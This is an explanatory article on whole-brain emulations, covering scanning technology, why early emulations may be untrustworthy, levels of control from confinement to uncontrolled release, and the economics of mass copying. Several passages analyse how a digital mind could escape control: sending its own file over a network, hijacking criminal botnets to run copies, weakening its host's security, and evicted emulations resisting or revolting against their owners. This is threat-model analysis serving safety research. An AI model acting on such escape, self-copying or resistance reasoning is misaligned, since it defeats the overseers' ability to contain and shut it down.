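# Releasing whole-brain emulations without controls, and whether untrustworthy emulations can build trustworthy ones

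## What an emulation is, and what it means to release one without controls

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for reproducing a particular person's brain in software. A laboratory would scan the brain in very fine detail, build a computer model from the scan and run it. The running model, called an emulation (also an "upload" or "em"), would think and act much as the person would. The person whose brain was scanned is called the original. No human emulation exists, so writing about how emulations would behave relies on argument, economic modelling and analogy. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), no method can yet record nearly all the neurons of any animal's brain at once, signal by signal.

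One question about emulations is whether anyone should ever release them without controls, so that nobody else limits how they copy or edit themselves, how fast they run or what they do in the world. A second is whether people could still use the first emulations to make trustworthy ones if the first cannot be trusted. The first question goes back to the economist Hanson (1994), who asked in *If Uploads Come First* what would happen if copyable human minds arrived before human-level artificial intelligence, and how governments should respond. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, extended it to the effects of competition among copies. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, raised the second question at a conference on artificial general intelligence.

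### How a brain would become a program

Researchers still use the definition that Sandberg and Bostrom drew up after a workshop in Oxford and published in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). Under this definition, a simulation gives the same outward results as the thing it models, while an emulation also goes through the same inner causal steps, at some chosen level of detail.

Sandberg and Bostrom formally distinguish simulating a system from emulating it. Suppose a system's state x(t) changes under inputs I by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own state X and rule F, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives nearly the same outputs. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A brain probably can't be emulated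 in this strict sense, because its dynamics are likely to be chaotic and two runs from almost identical states would drift apart. A looser standard may be workable, requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. An emulation that met this standard would sometimes act differently from its original, but only in ways the original might have acted.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make something up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. This difference matters for release because a released emulation would meet situations in which nobody had tested it. A record of past resemblance doesn't cover those situations, so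 confidence that the emulation would behave as its original would has to come from the mechanism they share.

Turning a brain into a program takes three stages. First, technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin sections and image them, a process that destroys the brain. Most participants in the Oxford workshop thought that a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres would be enough (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Second, software corrects distortions in the images, traces each neuron, finds the synapses where neurons connect, and estimates how each part behaves from its appearance. Third, a computer runs the simulation, updating the state of every part from moment to moment. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that running it at human speed would take from about 10^18 arithmetic operations a second, for a model of neurons and their firing, to 10^25, for one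 that also tracks the chemistry inside the cells.

A brain model alone would not work for long. People deprived of sensation or movement show mental deficits within days, so an emulation needs a body, either simulated or robotic, and surroundings for the body to act in. Simulating these would take comparatively little computing power, with a convincing virtual environment needing less than a thousandth as much as even the simplest of those brain models. A layer of supervisory software around all of this shares out computing power, collects diagnostic information, makes backups and runs the firewalls and encryption. Whoever commands this layer could control the emulation.

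The builders need to know the brain's parts, their connections and the local rules by which each part changes, but they never need to know how the brain produces thought. Hanson compares this to porting a program to a new machine without understanding what the program does. A laboratory could therefore run a mind without being able to read its intentions from the code.

An emulation's fidelity is how closely it matches its original in abilities, memory, character and values. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish three kinds of emulation: one that behaves like a human being but not necessarily a particular one, one that keeps most of a particular person's memories and skills, and one that could hold a normal job. They also list, but do not try to answer, the questions of whether an emulation would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as its original. The answers affect people's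 obligations to an emulation much more than they affect what it could do to people.

### What software allows and a body does not

An emulation is a file together with a machine that runs it. If the hardware can read out the emulation's current state and write it to another machine, as Hanson supposes, an operator can start the same mind there while the first keeps running. The two are identical at that moment and diverge as their experiences differ. A human worker takes about two decades to raise, but the copy starts with all of the first one's training. The main limit on the number of emulations is the supply of computers.

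Speed is the second difference. An emulation running at 100 times human speed does a century of thinking in one calendar year. A hundred copies at human speed do the same amount in total, for roughly the same amount of computation, but each lives through only one year, and none can use in March a conclusion that another will reach in December. The size of this disadvantage can be calculated with Amdahl's law, which Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, cites for computer processors. If workers can share a fraction f of a job, n of them finish it 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast as one. Suppose, for illustration, that a project would take one person a hundred years and that 90 per cent of it can be shared. The fast emulation finishes in a year. The hundred copies take nearly eleven years, because they need ten for the part that must be done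 in sequence and 0.9 of a year for the rest.

Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to run slower than a brain if computing power is the bottleneck. They also note that a signal takes about a millisecond to cross a human brain, so computers running one emulation together at human speed can be no more than 300 kilometres apart without adding delay. At 100 times human speed, the limit would be three kilometres.

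An operator can also save a snapshot of an emulation and restart from it later, once or many times. Hanson thinks of these snapshots as backups. If a fire destroys the machine, the emulation loses only what happened since the last save. Shulman suggests in his 2010 paper that an employer could save a snapshot of a rested, alert worker, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold. Testers could also use snapshots to put the same mind, in exactly the same condition each time, through any number of staged situations.

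Editing an emulation would at first be very crude. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon likens the brain to "spaghetti code", meaning code so tangled that it is hard to change in an orderly way. A team that had emulated a brain without understanding it would not know which connections carried a skill and which carried a loyalty. It could still alter the software to imitate a drug, a surgical operation or a genetic change, and see what happened. Shulman expects most such trials to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make it more productive. With copies and saved states, the team could discard the failures and repeat the trial thousands of times from the same starting point. It could therefore find a useful change long before anyone learned what else the change had done.

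### Two meanings of "insecure"

People who worry about insecure emulations may mean that the computers running them are poorly protected, or that the emulations are untrustworthy because nobody can rely on their motives or mental condition. Fixing one problem does little to fix the other. By contrast, Shulman writes in his 2012 abstract that it would be reassuring if the first widely used emulations were mentally stable, loyal to the existing order or the human population, and humane. An emulation could have some of these qualities without the others, for example by being stable and entirely loyal to a cruel government.

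An insecure host is a computer where someone can steal an emulation, or where intruders can alter or run it. The emulation may be the victim in this case. Hanson imagines pirates getting a single copy of an emulation, which leads to millions of illicit copies being tortured into slave labour.

| | Trustworthy mind | Untrustworthy mind |
|---|---|---|
| Secure host | A stable and humane emulation on a machine that outsiders cannot enter | A hostile or erratic emulation under good guard; thieves cannot take it, but its owner cannot rely on it either |
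| Insecure host | A humane emulation that a thief can copy, mistreat or edit | A hostile or erratic emulation that intruders can take and that may find its own way out |

All four combinations are possible, though one fault can cause the other. A thief who steals a trustworthy emulation can edit it until it is no longer trustworthy, and an untrustworthy emulation with the right skills can weaken its host's security from the inside. Good security may even hinder supervision. If only the emulation holds the key to its own machine, anyone who wants to check on it is locked out along with the thieves.

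### Degrees of control

Many arrangements are possible between running an emulation on a sealed machine and giving it complete freedom. They differ in what the emulation can reach, whether it can copy and edit itself, how fast it runs and who owns the hardware.

| | Confinement | Partial control | Uncontrolled release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the world | Messages that people check before anyone acts on them | Approved tasks and contacts, with monitoring | Any network, machine or person it can reach |
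| Copying | Only supervisors start copies | A quota, a licence or a tax on each copy | As many copies as it can find hardware for |
| Editing | None by the emulation itself | Changes that have first passed tests on a separate copy | Any change to itself or its copies |
| Speed | Slow enough for people to follow | A fixed ceiling | Whatever the hardware allows |
| Hardware | Supervisors own it and can switch it off | The emulation rents it under enforceable terms | The emulation holds it, and nobody else can shut it down |

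An arrangement can be strict in one row and loose in another, but the rows depend on each other. A ban on copying does little if the emulation has an open network connection, because it could try to send its own file elsewhere. Speed affects every kind of supervision. If an emulation runs at 100 times human speed and someone checks on it once a day, it spends more than three months of its own time alone between checks.

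Hardware probably matters most, since an emulation needs it both to copy itself and to run faster, and could get more by buying or stealing it. Sotala estimates that a digital mind able to hijack as many computers as the largest criminal networks of his day could run 12,000 copies of itself, if home computers became a hundred times more powerful and one mind needed 10^13 operations a second. But Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest estimate for a model detailed enough to capture an individual brain is 10^18 operations a second. At that rate the same stolen machines could not run even one copy at human speed, so the danger of theft on this scale depends on how powerful computers have become by the time emulations arrive.

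Hanson considers policies that fall at different points on this range: forbidding emulation, forbidding or restricting copies, taxing emulations, and admitting them to ordinary economic and legal life. Shulman's 2010 paper mentions rules on reproduction and on experiments with the software. An emulation admitted to ordinary life is far from confined, but it must still answer to courts and creditors, and so lives within limits set by others, provided somebody can enforce them. Uncontrolled release means that no such limit is effective. The term describes the emulation's circumstances and implies nothing about its character. Even an emulation with great self-restraint is uncontrolled if nothing else holds it back. An emulation is also uncontrolled if it lives under strict laws that no police force can enforce.

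### Releasing an emulation and publishing the technology

A laboratory could release an emulation but keep its methods secret. That one mind and any copies it made of itself would be at large, but nobody else could scan and emulate a new person. Or the laboratory could publish its scanning methods and emulator program but keep all its emulations confined. No emulation would be at large yet, but any group with a scanner and enough computers could make its own emulations and decide what controls to put on them.

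Publishing a saved state falls between the two. The file contains a particular person, and anyone with the hardware could run that person at any speed, in any number and with any alterations. The laboratory would lose control as completely as if it had let the emulation go, but the copies might gain no freedom, since each would in practice belong to whoever had downloaded it. Hanson's pirated slaves would be in that position, out of reach of public authority and wholly controlled by private owners.

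## Why the first working emulations may be untrustworthy

An emulation inherits its original's good character only if it runs on the same mechanism. Nobody has yet fully copied that mechanism for any animal, even a worm with 300 neurons. The table shows the state of the field in autumn 2025, when Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed five species.

### What laboratories have mapped and simulated

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped, synapse by synapse | Activity recorded | What the models reproduce |
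|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, in about ten animals | About half the neurons at once | Zigzag crawling, steering by chemical traces |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking unfinished | About 80 per cent of the brain, roughly once a second | Holding position in a current, some control of the eyes |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete for a female brain and a male central nervous system | Most of the brain, without separating every cell | Feeding and grooming circuits, motion vision |
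| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2 per cent of the brain | Up to a million neurons, twice a second | Responses of the visual cortex to films |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | Tiny samples from patients | Little beyond tests of whether computers can cope with the scale |

The most striking result comes from the fruit fly. In 2024 Shiu, who also co-wrote the survey, and his colleagues built a model from the wiring of some 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Each model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The team tuned only one number, the basic strength of a synapse, and used it throughout the brain. They set it so that stimulating the sugar sensors made a mouthpart motor neuron fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. Then they switched neurons on and off in the model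 and compared the results with experiments on living flies. The model got 91 per cent of 164 predictions right.

Wiring alone evidently explains a good deal. But the model covers only reflex-like behaviour, its neurons are silent until stimulated, and it has no body. It also does not explain how one fly differs from another.

Models that predict a worm's brain activity well at first can quickly lose accuracy. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. Predicting two minutes of activity would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

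Cost is one obstacle to emulating a human brain. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 for recent zebrafish work, but even at $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost more than $8 trillion. Most of the expense used to be human labour. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and correcting the software's tracing errors another $7–21 billion. Newer AI tools have sharply cut the cost of correction. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation is probably "a few decades" away.

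Money may not solve the other obstacle, which is recording neural activity. A laboratory can image preserved tissue for as long as it likes, but it has to record activity while the brain is alive. Light also scatters so much in brain tissue that microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording single cells across the human brain will probably never be feasible, for ethical as well as physical reasons. The builders of a human emulation would then have a wiring map of their original but almost no record of how its neurons behaved, and would have to estimate that behaviour from animals and small samples of human tissue.

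### What the scan leaves out

Electron microscopes show the shapes of neurons and where they touch. They show much less about the receptors and ion channels that determine how strongly a neuron responds, or about neuromodulators, the chemicals that alter the behaviour of whole groups of neurons. In people, neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin help regulate motivation and mood.

In the worm, Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the wiring map did not predict, because some signals travel outside the synapses. Biologists have matched 461 pairs of signalling peptides and receptors in this animal, and no simulation of the worm includes these pairs.

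These omissions might harm character more than skill. Much of the cortex, which does a large share of human reasoning, repeats a similar structure, so a good model of one patch may work for many others. The hypothalamus and its neighbours, which drive fear, hunger and parental care, consist of many small groups of cells that each work differently. A project might therefore reproduce human reasoning correctly some years before it reproduces concern for other people.

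This is conjecture, and one objection is that people with no motivation get very little done, so an emulation with badly broken drives would probably fail at its work too, and its builders would notice. Small errors are more worrying because they might never show in the emulation's work. For example, another person's distress might matter slightly less to the emulation than it did to the original person.

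Learning is another problem, because a brain stores long-term memories partly by growing and pruning connections, and most models leave this out. An emulation with fixed connections might hold a sensible conversation and remember none of it the next day. To make it useful, the builders would have to give it rules for learning. If those rules differed from the original brain's, every experience would make the emulation a little less like the person they had scanned.

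Bostrom thought the first emulation would probably fall short of full fidelity. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he described a "distorted" emulation that could do most of the intellectual work of the person it was copied from, but with dispositions that are in some ways not human.

### Filling the gaps by training

When builders can't measure a quantity, they can use machine learning to search for it. A program repeatedly adjusts the unknown numbers to improve its score on some task. Researchers already do this for parts of the fly's brain.

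Lappalainen and colleagues knew the wiring of part of the fly's visual system but not the strengths of its connections. They built a model of 45,000 neurons and trained it to detect movement in film clips. The trained model reproduced preferences for particular directions of movement that experimenters had found in real neurons, and it depended heavily on correct wiring. Training a model to perform a task can therefore recover real properties of neurons, at least when the wiring map is good and the circuit evolved to do that task.

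Cowley and colleagues had less anatomical data. They filmed 459 pairs of courting flies, silencing one of 23 types of visual neuron in each group of males, and trained a network to predict the male's movements and song. The network learned something about the fly's brain from behaviour alone, but its internal activity matched recordings from real neurons only loosely, with a correlation of 35 per cent.

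Counting the unknowns shows why to expect a loose match. Suppose a model has p unknown numbers and its tests impose k independent conditions, with k much smaller than p. The solutions then typically form a family with p − k dimensions, and every member passes every test. Shiu's fly model had one unknown, but if each of its 50 million synapses had its own unknown strength, 164 tests would leave almost all of them free to vary. Two members of the family could behave identically in the laboratory but quite differently outside it. The missing biological measurements matter so much because they would shrink the family by ruling out impossible values.

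Training is likely to restore ability more readily than character because ability is much easier to score. A computer can check a million answers to arithmetic or programming problems, but nobody has an answer key for loyalty or kindness. The builders could train the emulation to imitate records of its original's conduct, but those records would be small and would mostly cover ordinary life. A search for high scores also isn't limited to human ways of getting them. The result could be a hybrid, human where the data were good and artificial elsewhere, that behaved like its original for half a minute and then less and less like it.

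How bad this would be depends on how much the builders have to fill in. If a person's skills and values use the same circuits, recovering one will also recover some of the other. But frontal lobe injuries sometimes leave a person's memory and test scores largely intact while changing how that person treats others, which suggests that skills can survive when values do not.

### Repairing a damaged emulation until it can work

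The first attempts at a human emulation may produce minds that are confused, in pain, or missing most of their memories, because tissue can deteriorate before preservation, sections can tear, and tracing software can join the wrong neurons. A laboratory that had spent billions on such a mind would be tempted to alter it by trial and error, restarting from a saved state as Shulman describes, until it could do something useful.

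Suppose engineers try 10,000 alterations, of which 100 produce an emulation that can work, and 10 of those also preserve the original person's character. If the engineers test only whether an emulation can work, they have a one in ten chance of choosing one with the right character. The odds could easily be worse, because some changes of character would improve output. An emulation that no longer missed its family, or no longer minded being deleted at the end of a shift, might do better on every test than a faithful one.

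Testing whether emulations can work would at least screen out the most disturbed minds, since someone in constant terror is unlikely to do a job well. It would be much less useful for detecting amnesia. Some patients with brain damage keep their old skills after losing much of their memory of events, so an emulation could be a competent engineer but not remember the people and promises that had kept the original person honest.

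### Who would agree to the scan

Even a perfect emulation would be only as trustworthy as the person scanned. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* discusses the hope that emulation could multiply trusted human thinking during a critical period. This would work only if the project first scanned somebody whom others had good reason to trust.

The scan destroys the brain and early versions would often fail, so most people would refuse. Those who agreed might be close to death, convinced that the copy would be a continuation of themselves, or devoted to a cause that they expected their copies to serve. Some might want what the first emulations could have, such as great speed and any number of copies. A government could choose a soldier for obedience. Nobody has recruited for such a scan, so there is no direct evidence about any of this. None of these motives proves bad character,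 and a dying person might volunteer out of generosity, but the group would be far from a random sample of humanity.

The need for data could narrow the pool of candidates further. Researchers currently record from single neurons in living people only in clinical settings. If a good emulation needed such recordings, the best-documented candidates would be people with electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, and some of them would have disorders that a cautious project would want to avoid.

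Copying makes the choice of each volunteer matter more. If one person in a hundred would abuse a position of power, 10,000 separately recruited workers would include about a hundred such people, and the other 9,900 could notice and restrain them. If the workers were instead 10,000 copies of a single volunteer, either all of them would abuse their power or none would.

Unlike most of the other faults, this one can be addressed before the technology exists. A project could interview candidates for years, talk to people who knew them when they held power over others, and reject anyone who seemed too eager, but a laboratory racing a competitor would find it hard to wait that long.

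### Partial emulations and the case against the research

The argument so far has been about completed emulations. Some critics of the research see more danger in the years before anyone completes one, when laboratories would have partial brain emulations. A partial emulation is software that reproduces some useful workings of the brain but not a whole person. Examples would include a model of how a single neuron learns over several weeks and an emulated patch of cortex.

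The critics point out that some parts of the problem are far harder than others. A human brain is about 3,000 times the size of a mouse's. The surface of a brain is easier to reach than its depths, and common cell types provide more data than rare ones. A short recording can capture electrical signals that last a few milliseconds, but it will miss changes in gene activity that take hours or days. Researchers will solve these problems at different times, so for many years they will be able to run some parts of a brain but not the rest.

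AI developers could use those parts, because they want capable systems and don't need to reproduce a person. On this view, even an emulation of a harmless mouse could be dangerous. Another group could copy the method, make the mouse's cortex many times larger and train it on whatever they liked. The resulting system might be powerful, and it would lack whatever makes humans care about one another.

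The critics conclude that research that gets between about 5 and 95 per cent of the way to a human emulation does harm, and that the great benefit comes only near the end. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody knows how to measure the distance. Because a project does harm along the way whether or not it succeeds, it is worth starting only if the benefit of success, multiplied by the probability of success, is greater than the harm. The critics think that a finished emulation could be enormously valuable, but that the probability of success is small and the harm is large.

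Secrecy would reduce H, but the critics doubt that such a large, long project could keep its methods secret. They also don't think a team could avoid the problem by copying the brain without trying to understand it, because tools that can copy a whole brain can also copy part of one, and would probably do so earlier.

The critics list several ways they could be wrong. The wider strategic situation might justify a crash programme even if every step of their argument holds. An emulation of the brain's electrical activity that could not learn might be useful and fairly easy to make. Partial emulations might be much harder to exploit than they fear. Another group might already have extracted the brain's most powerful methods but not yet built a dangerous AI from them, in which case an emulation project would reveal little new. Some kinds of brain research, such as mapping connections without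 studying how the brain learns, might do more good than harm.

Supporters of connectomics, the mapping of neural connections, base their reply on that last possibility. A wiring map records the brain at a single moment. It may hold what an animal has learned, but it reveals little about how the animal learns, which is what an AI developer would want to know. Laboratories have also studied small samples of the cortex so thoroughly that a map of the whole brain would add little about it. The map would add much more about the hypothalamus and similar regions, where researchers now study one small group of cells at a time. If compassion starts there, a map could help engineers build other minds that have it. The supporters admit that the work might speed up AI slightly, but they think the benefits justify it. The critics answer that researchers have accepted such trade-offs before in the name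 of AI safety and have misjudged them. The two sides largely agree, however, that projects aimed directly at a human emulation are harmful by default.

The least certain step in the critics' case is that AI developers will use what neuroscience learns, since they have borrowed little from brain data so far. The critics say this is because neuroscience has had little to offer. They add that if a finished emulation could do something valuable that existing AI can't, that ability must enter a computer at some point, and others could copy it before the emulation was complete. But this would work only if the ability could function without the rest of the brain. The fear that training will restore an emulation's skills without its original's character depends on a similar assumption. If human abilities depend on the whole brain working together, partial emulations will be less useful to AI developers,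 and an emulation that works well will be more likely to have its original's character too.

### Measuring character as well as skill

Zanichelli and colleagues find that the field has no standard way to evaluate an emulation. They suggest scales for several qualities, including how a model behaves in unfamiliar situations, whether it can keep learning for seconds, days or years, and how much of a personality it has. No existing model does well on all the qualities they rate. They leave aside whether a particular individual's personality would survive the process.

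Experiments on animals could begin to show whether an emulation behaves like the individual it was copied from. Even genetically identical fruit flies differ in their habits, with some tending to turn left and others right, and these preferences persist for days. A laboratory could record one fly's habits, map its brain, run the model in a simulated body and measure how much the emulation's behaviour differs from the original's. It could then compare that difference with how much one fly's behaviour varies from day to day and how much different flies vary from each other. If the difference is about as small as the day-to-day variation, the emulation resembles its original as closely as the original resembles itself. If it is closer to the variation between flies, the emulation behaves like a fly but does not reproduce that particular fly's habits. Shiu's team's tests of 164 predictions could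 not distinguish between these two results.

Mice would provide a harder test, since genetically identical mice differ in anxiety, sociability and willingness to explore. The comparison should also include situations not used in training, and interventions such as giving a drug or silencing a group of neurons. A model that had only learned to imitate the animal's habits would probably respond wrongly to these interventions. The tests would have to run for weeks to show whether the emulation changed with experience as the original animal would.

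Psychologists could make similar comparisons for people, using personality tests and reports from those who know the person well. But trust depends heavily on rare behavior, such as keeping a promise to one's own disadvantage or refusing a bribe that nobody would ever discover. Testers could stage many such temptations for an emulation, but they would still need to know what the original person would have done. No comparison is possible for some situations, because no human has ever run at 100 times normal speed or worked alongside 10,000 copies of themselves.

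The laboratory would also have to measure the original before the scan. If it later wanted to know about a trait it had not tested, it could consult old records and people who had known the original, or ask the emulation.

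## What happens to a population of emulations that nobody controls

Even a good test of character describes an emulation only at the time of its release. After an uncontrolled release, people would have to live with the emulations that existed a few years later, and which emulations those were would depend on which had made the most copies of themselves.

### Copying until wages fall to the rent

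In 1994 Hanson imagined an emulation who works as a contract lawyer and has no strong feelings about whether more copies of her should exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, while the copy would start with nothing. She might well agree if she thought the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. The copy would not need savings, because a lender could buy its hardware and take repayment from its wages.

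Suppose, using invented figures, that 100,000 human contract lawyers each earn $150,000 a year, that clients will spend the same $15 billion a year on contract work whatever the price, and that hardware to run one emulation at human speed rents for $18,000 a year, including power and cooling. The first copy then earns $132,000 a year more than it costs to run. Each additional copy lowers the wage slightly, but lenders will keep funding copies as long as any profit remains.

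io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* gives Hanson's account of where the fall would stop. In symbols, the wage for a job would settle at w = r + T/n + c. Here r is the rent, T is the cost of training an emulation for the job, n is the number of trained copies, and c is whatever extra it takes to bring a second productive emulation into the competition. If scanning and training the lawyer cost $750 million, the lenders want that back within a year, and c is $1,000, then

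w = 18,000 + 750,000,000/750,000 + 1,000 = $20,000.

At that wage, the clients' $15 billion pays for 750,000 lawyers. The profession has grown more than sevenfold, yet a human lawyer must either leave it or take an 87 per cent pay cut. Computer rental now accounts for $13.5 billion of the clients' spending.

The result would be the same even if most emulations refused such low pay. If a small minority accept it, and they are too many to agree to hold out for more, they fill the profession, perhaps mostly as copies of one person, and the others find no work. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, estimates that by the time laboratories had scanned 1,000 people and found 1,000 useful ways to adjust a mind, almost all wages would be within about four times the cost of the hardware and its utilities.

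Deleting copies makes labour cheaper still. In the example, an emulation that works eight hours a day and rests for sixteen occupies its hardware around the clock, so each hour of work costs about $6.16. A copy that starts fresh, works for eight hours and is then deleted costs only $2.05 an hour. Hanson expects short-lived copies to do most of the work, although whatever they learn is lost. An employer could instead retire a copy. Running costs are roughly proportional to speed, so a retired emulation living at a thousandth of human speed would cost $18 a year.

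The forecast depends on the order in which technologies arrive. Hanson assumes that when emulations appear, AI will be less than halfway to human ability, so employers will still badly need humanlike workers. Progress in AI since he wrote has made that assumption much less plausible. If cheap AI were already doing lawyers' work, their wages would have fallen before anyone copied a lawyer, and the copies would earn far less.

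### What biological workers and owners of capital would receive

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, works out the effect on a whole economy. Output is

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Labour consists of human workers plus any machine workers, such as emulations, that can do the same jobs. The exponents α, β and γ measure how strongly output responds to each input.

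At first, machine workers cost too much to build. Ordinary computers make human workers more productive, and wages rise with output per person. Later, machine workers become worth building, and investors build whichever earns more per dollar, ordinary computers or machine workers, until both earn the same. A computer has to earn its owner the interest on its price plus the value it loses as newer machines get cheaper. If interest rates are steady and computer prices fall at a steady rate, the amount it has to earn falls in step with its price, and so do wages. With prices halving every two years, as Hanson assumes, a wage of $20,000 would be $625 ten years later.

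Total output would meanwhile grow much faster. Using deliberately cautious figures (α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02), Hanson calculates growth of 4.3 per cent a year without machine workers and 45 per cent with them. Output would double every 18 months instead of every 16 years. On the same figures, the number of machine workers would double about every ten months, so each worker's share of output would shrink even as the total grew.

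People who own capital could do very well. Take a lawyer who loses her $150,000 salary but has shares that pay her $10,000 a year. If she reinvests enough to keep her shares a constant fraction of all capital, her income from them reaches about $150,000 after six years, though she would have to support herself until then. A colleague with no shares would have to rely on charity, which Hanson suggests might include an offer to become an emulation.

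Some jobs might survive because customers insist on a human being. Hanson calculates that if these jobs kept labour's share at 5 per cent, output would double every 27 months and human wages would rise with it. Bryan Caplan, an economist who disputes much else in Hanson's forecasts, writes on Econlib that he and Hanson came to agree that wages would fall to subsistence for both humans and machines, but that the few biological humans could still live well above subsistence.

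That comfort depends on the emulations continuing to respect human property while doing nearly all the work. Hanson argued in 1994 that they probably would. He compared them to short people, who could try to kill all the tall people but don't, because blond people might be next and some of their best friends are tall. He thought the safest course was to let emulations live, lend and trade through the same institutions as everyone else.

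MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] "Evicting" brain emulations*, summarises a 2008 post in which Shulman warned that emulations could be evicted from their hardware whenever a slightly better model appears. When wages barely cover the rent, an emulation that gets 5 per cent less done than the newest version can't pay for its hardware. Those facing eviction would have a strong reason to resist, and might be smarter, faster and more united than the biological humans who owned the machines. Even without new models, emulations would grow old. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson expects their minds to become inflexible with experience until they can no longer earn enough to support themselves and someone erases them. If somebody could guarantee emulations a cheap retirement, they would have much less motive to revolt.

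### How quickly a small advantage spreads

The emulations that earn the most from a given amount of hardware can pay for the most copies. Call all the copies descended from one scan a line. Suppose a line begins as a fraction p of the population, and in each round of copying it multiplies by 1 + s for every 1 by which the others multiply. After n rounds, the ratio of that line to everyone else is

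p/(1 − p) × (1 + s)^n.

A line of emulations that starts at 1 per cent of the population and multiplies 10 per cent faster per round than the rest makes up half the population after about 48 rounds, because ln 99 / ln 1.1 is 48.2. After another 48 rounds, it makes up 99 per cent. If a round takes a week, the line reaches half in about eleven months.

| Starting share | Rounds to reach half, with a 1% advantage | With a 10% advantage | With a 50% advantage |
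|---|---|---|---|
| One in a hundred | 462 | 48 | 11 |
| One in a million | 1,388 | 145 | 34 |
| One in a billion | 2,083 | 217 | 51 |

Starting out rare delays a line of emulations surprisingly little. A line that starts as a billionth of the population needs only about four and a half times as many rounds as one that starts as a hundredth.

Children inherit their parents' temperament only loosely, and the economy now changes much faster than human generations do, but a copy of an emulation inherits its whole temperament at once. Hanson concluded that copying would make the evolution of human values a powerful force again, and that lenders would speed it up. To get their money back, lenders would look for capable people with unusual and adaptable values, who would work hard for little and still think life worth living.

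Emulations would probably also come to fear death less. Suppose a venture needs ten copies at $20,000 each. Nine will fail and lose their hardware, and the tenth will earn $300,000. An emulation that dreads the loss of those nine copies turns down a $100,000 profit. Another sees that loss as like forgetting a party after drinking too much, so it accepts. It and its copies then have $100,000 more to spend on making further copies.

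A line of emulations that copied itself just for company would grow at first, then run out of money. In the long run, selection would favour whoever got the greatest return from spending on copies, skills and rest. Hanson therefore expects emulations to give up comforts that don't pay for themselves, but not to become as poor as possible.

All of this can happen without any individual mind changing. If laboratories have scanned 1,000 people, selection can only change how common those people's existing values are. New values would have to come from ageing, hard circumstances or alteration. Hanson mentions that they might also arise if copies in a family of a million try hard to differ from one another, as twins who grow up together do.

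Economists disagree about whom this sorting would favour. Hanson expects emulations to be as exceptional as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions, and to work perhaps twelve hours a day, but otherwise to behave much as people do now. He uses this resemblance to predict how they would marry, worship and form alliances. Caplan (Econlib, 2016) objects that employers would mostly copy humble workaholics who have little personal life and serve without complaint. Emulations would then not resemble ordinary people, and most of Hanson's detailed predictions would be wrong. The answer probably depends on the job, since checking invoices takes less initiative than running a company. A docile population might be less likely to revolt, but it would also more readily do whatever its employers wanted.

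### What competition could remove

Emulations that work hard for low pay might not be miserable. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns readers against imagining themselves in the emulation's place, because the emulations would not be typical people, most of whom would hate to work constantly and never see their families again. *Superintelligence 18*, a summary of part of the same book, lists reasons they might be happy: employers would choose people who like work, happy workers may work harder, and emulations would not suffer injuries.

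Bostrom's 2004 essay, *The Future of Human Evolution*, raises a deeper worry about what would happen after many more rounds of selection. Shulman cites it for the danger that competition among emulations could largely remove happiness, conscious experience and humour from the future. People presumably evolved play, friendship and jokes because these helped their ancestors survive and raise children. These activities might not help emulations that have to pay for hardware to survive, because anything that used computing power and earned nothing would only add to their costs.

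Leisure shows how strong the pressure could be. If a line spends 10 per cent of its computing on leisure that does nothing for its work, a line that gives up leisure can run about 11 per cent more workers on the same hardware. Starting from 1 per cent of the population, the line without leisure reaches half after 44 rounds of copying. Some leisure helps people to work, and competition would not eliminate it.

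Consciousness could disappear in a similar way if it turned out to be an inefficient way to get work done. Bostrom also suggests that minds might outsource more and more of their thinking. An emulation might first rent a better calculator, then a better memory, then a better judge of contracts, until little of the original person remained in the work. A civilisation could become rich and technologically advanced while containing no conscious beings to enjoy it.

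The weakest point in the argument is whether consciousness can be separated from useful thought, which nobody knows. A faithful emulation would copy the brain's whole working mechanism, so if consciousness comes from that mechanism, ordinary copying would preserve it. To remove it, engineers would have to understand the brain well enough to replace large parts of it, or alter it blindly until they found a version that needed less computation. The loss of leisure is easier to foresee, since it only requires choosing people who want little of it.

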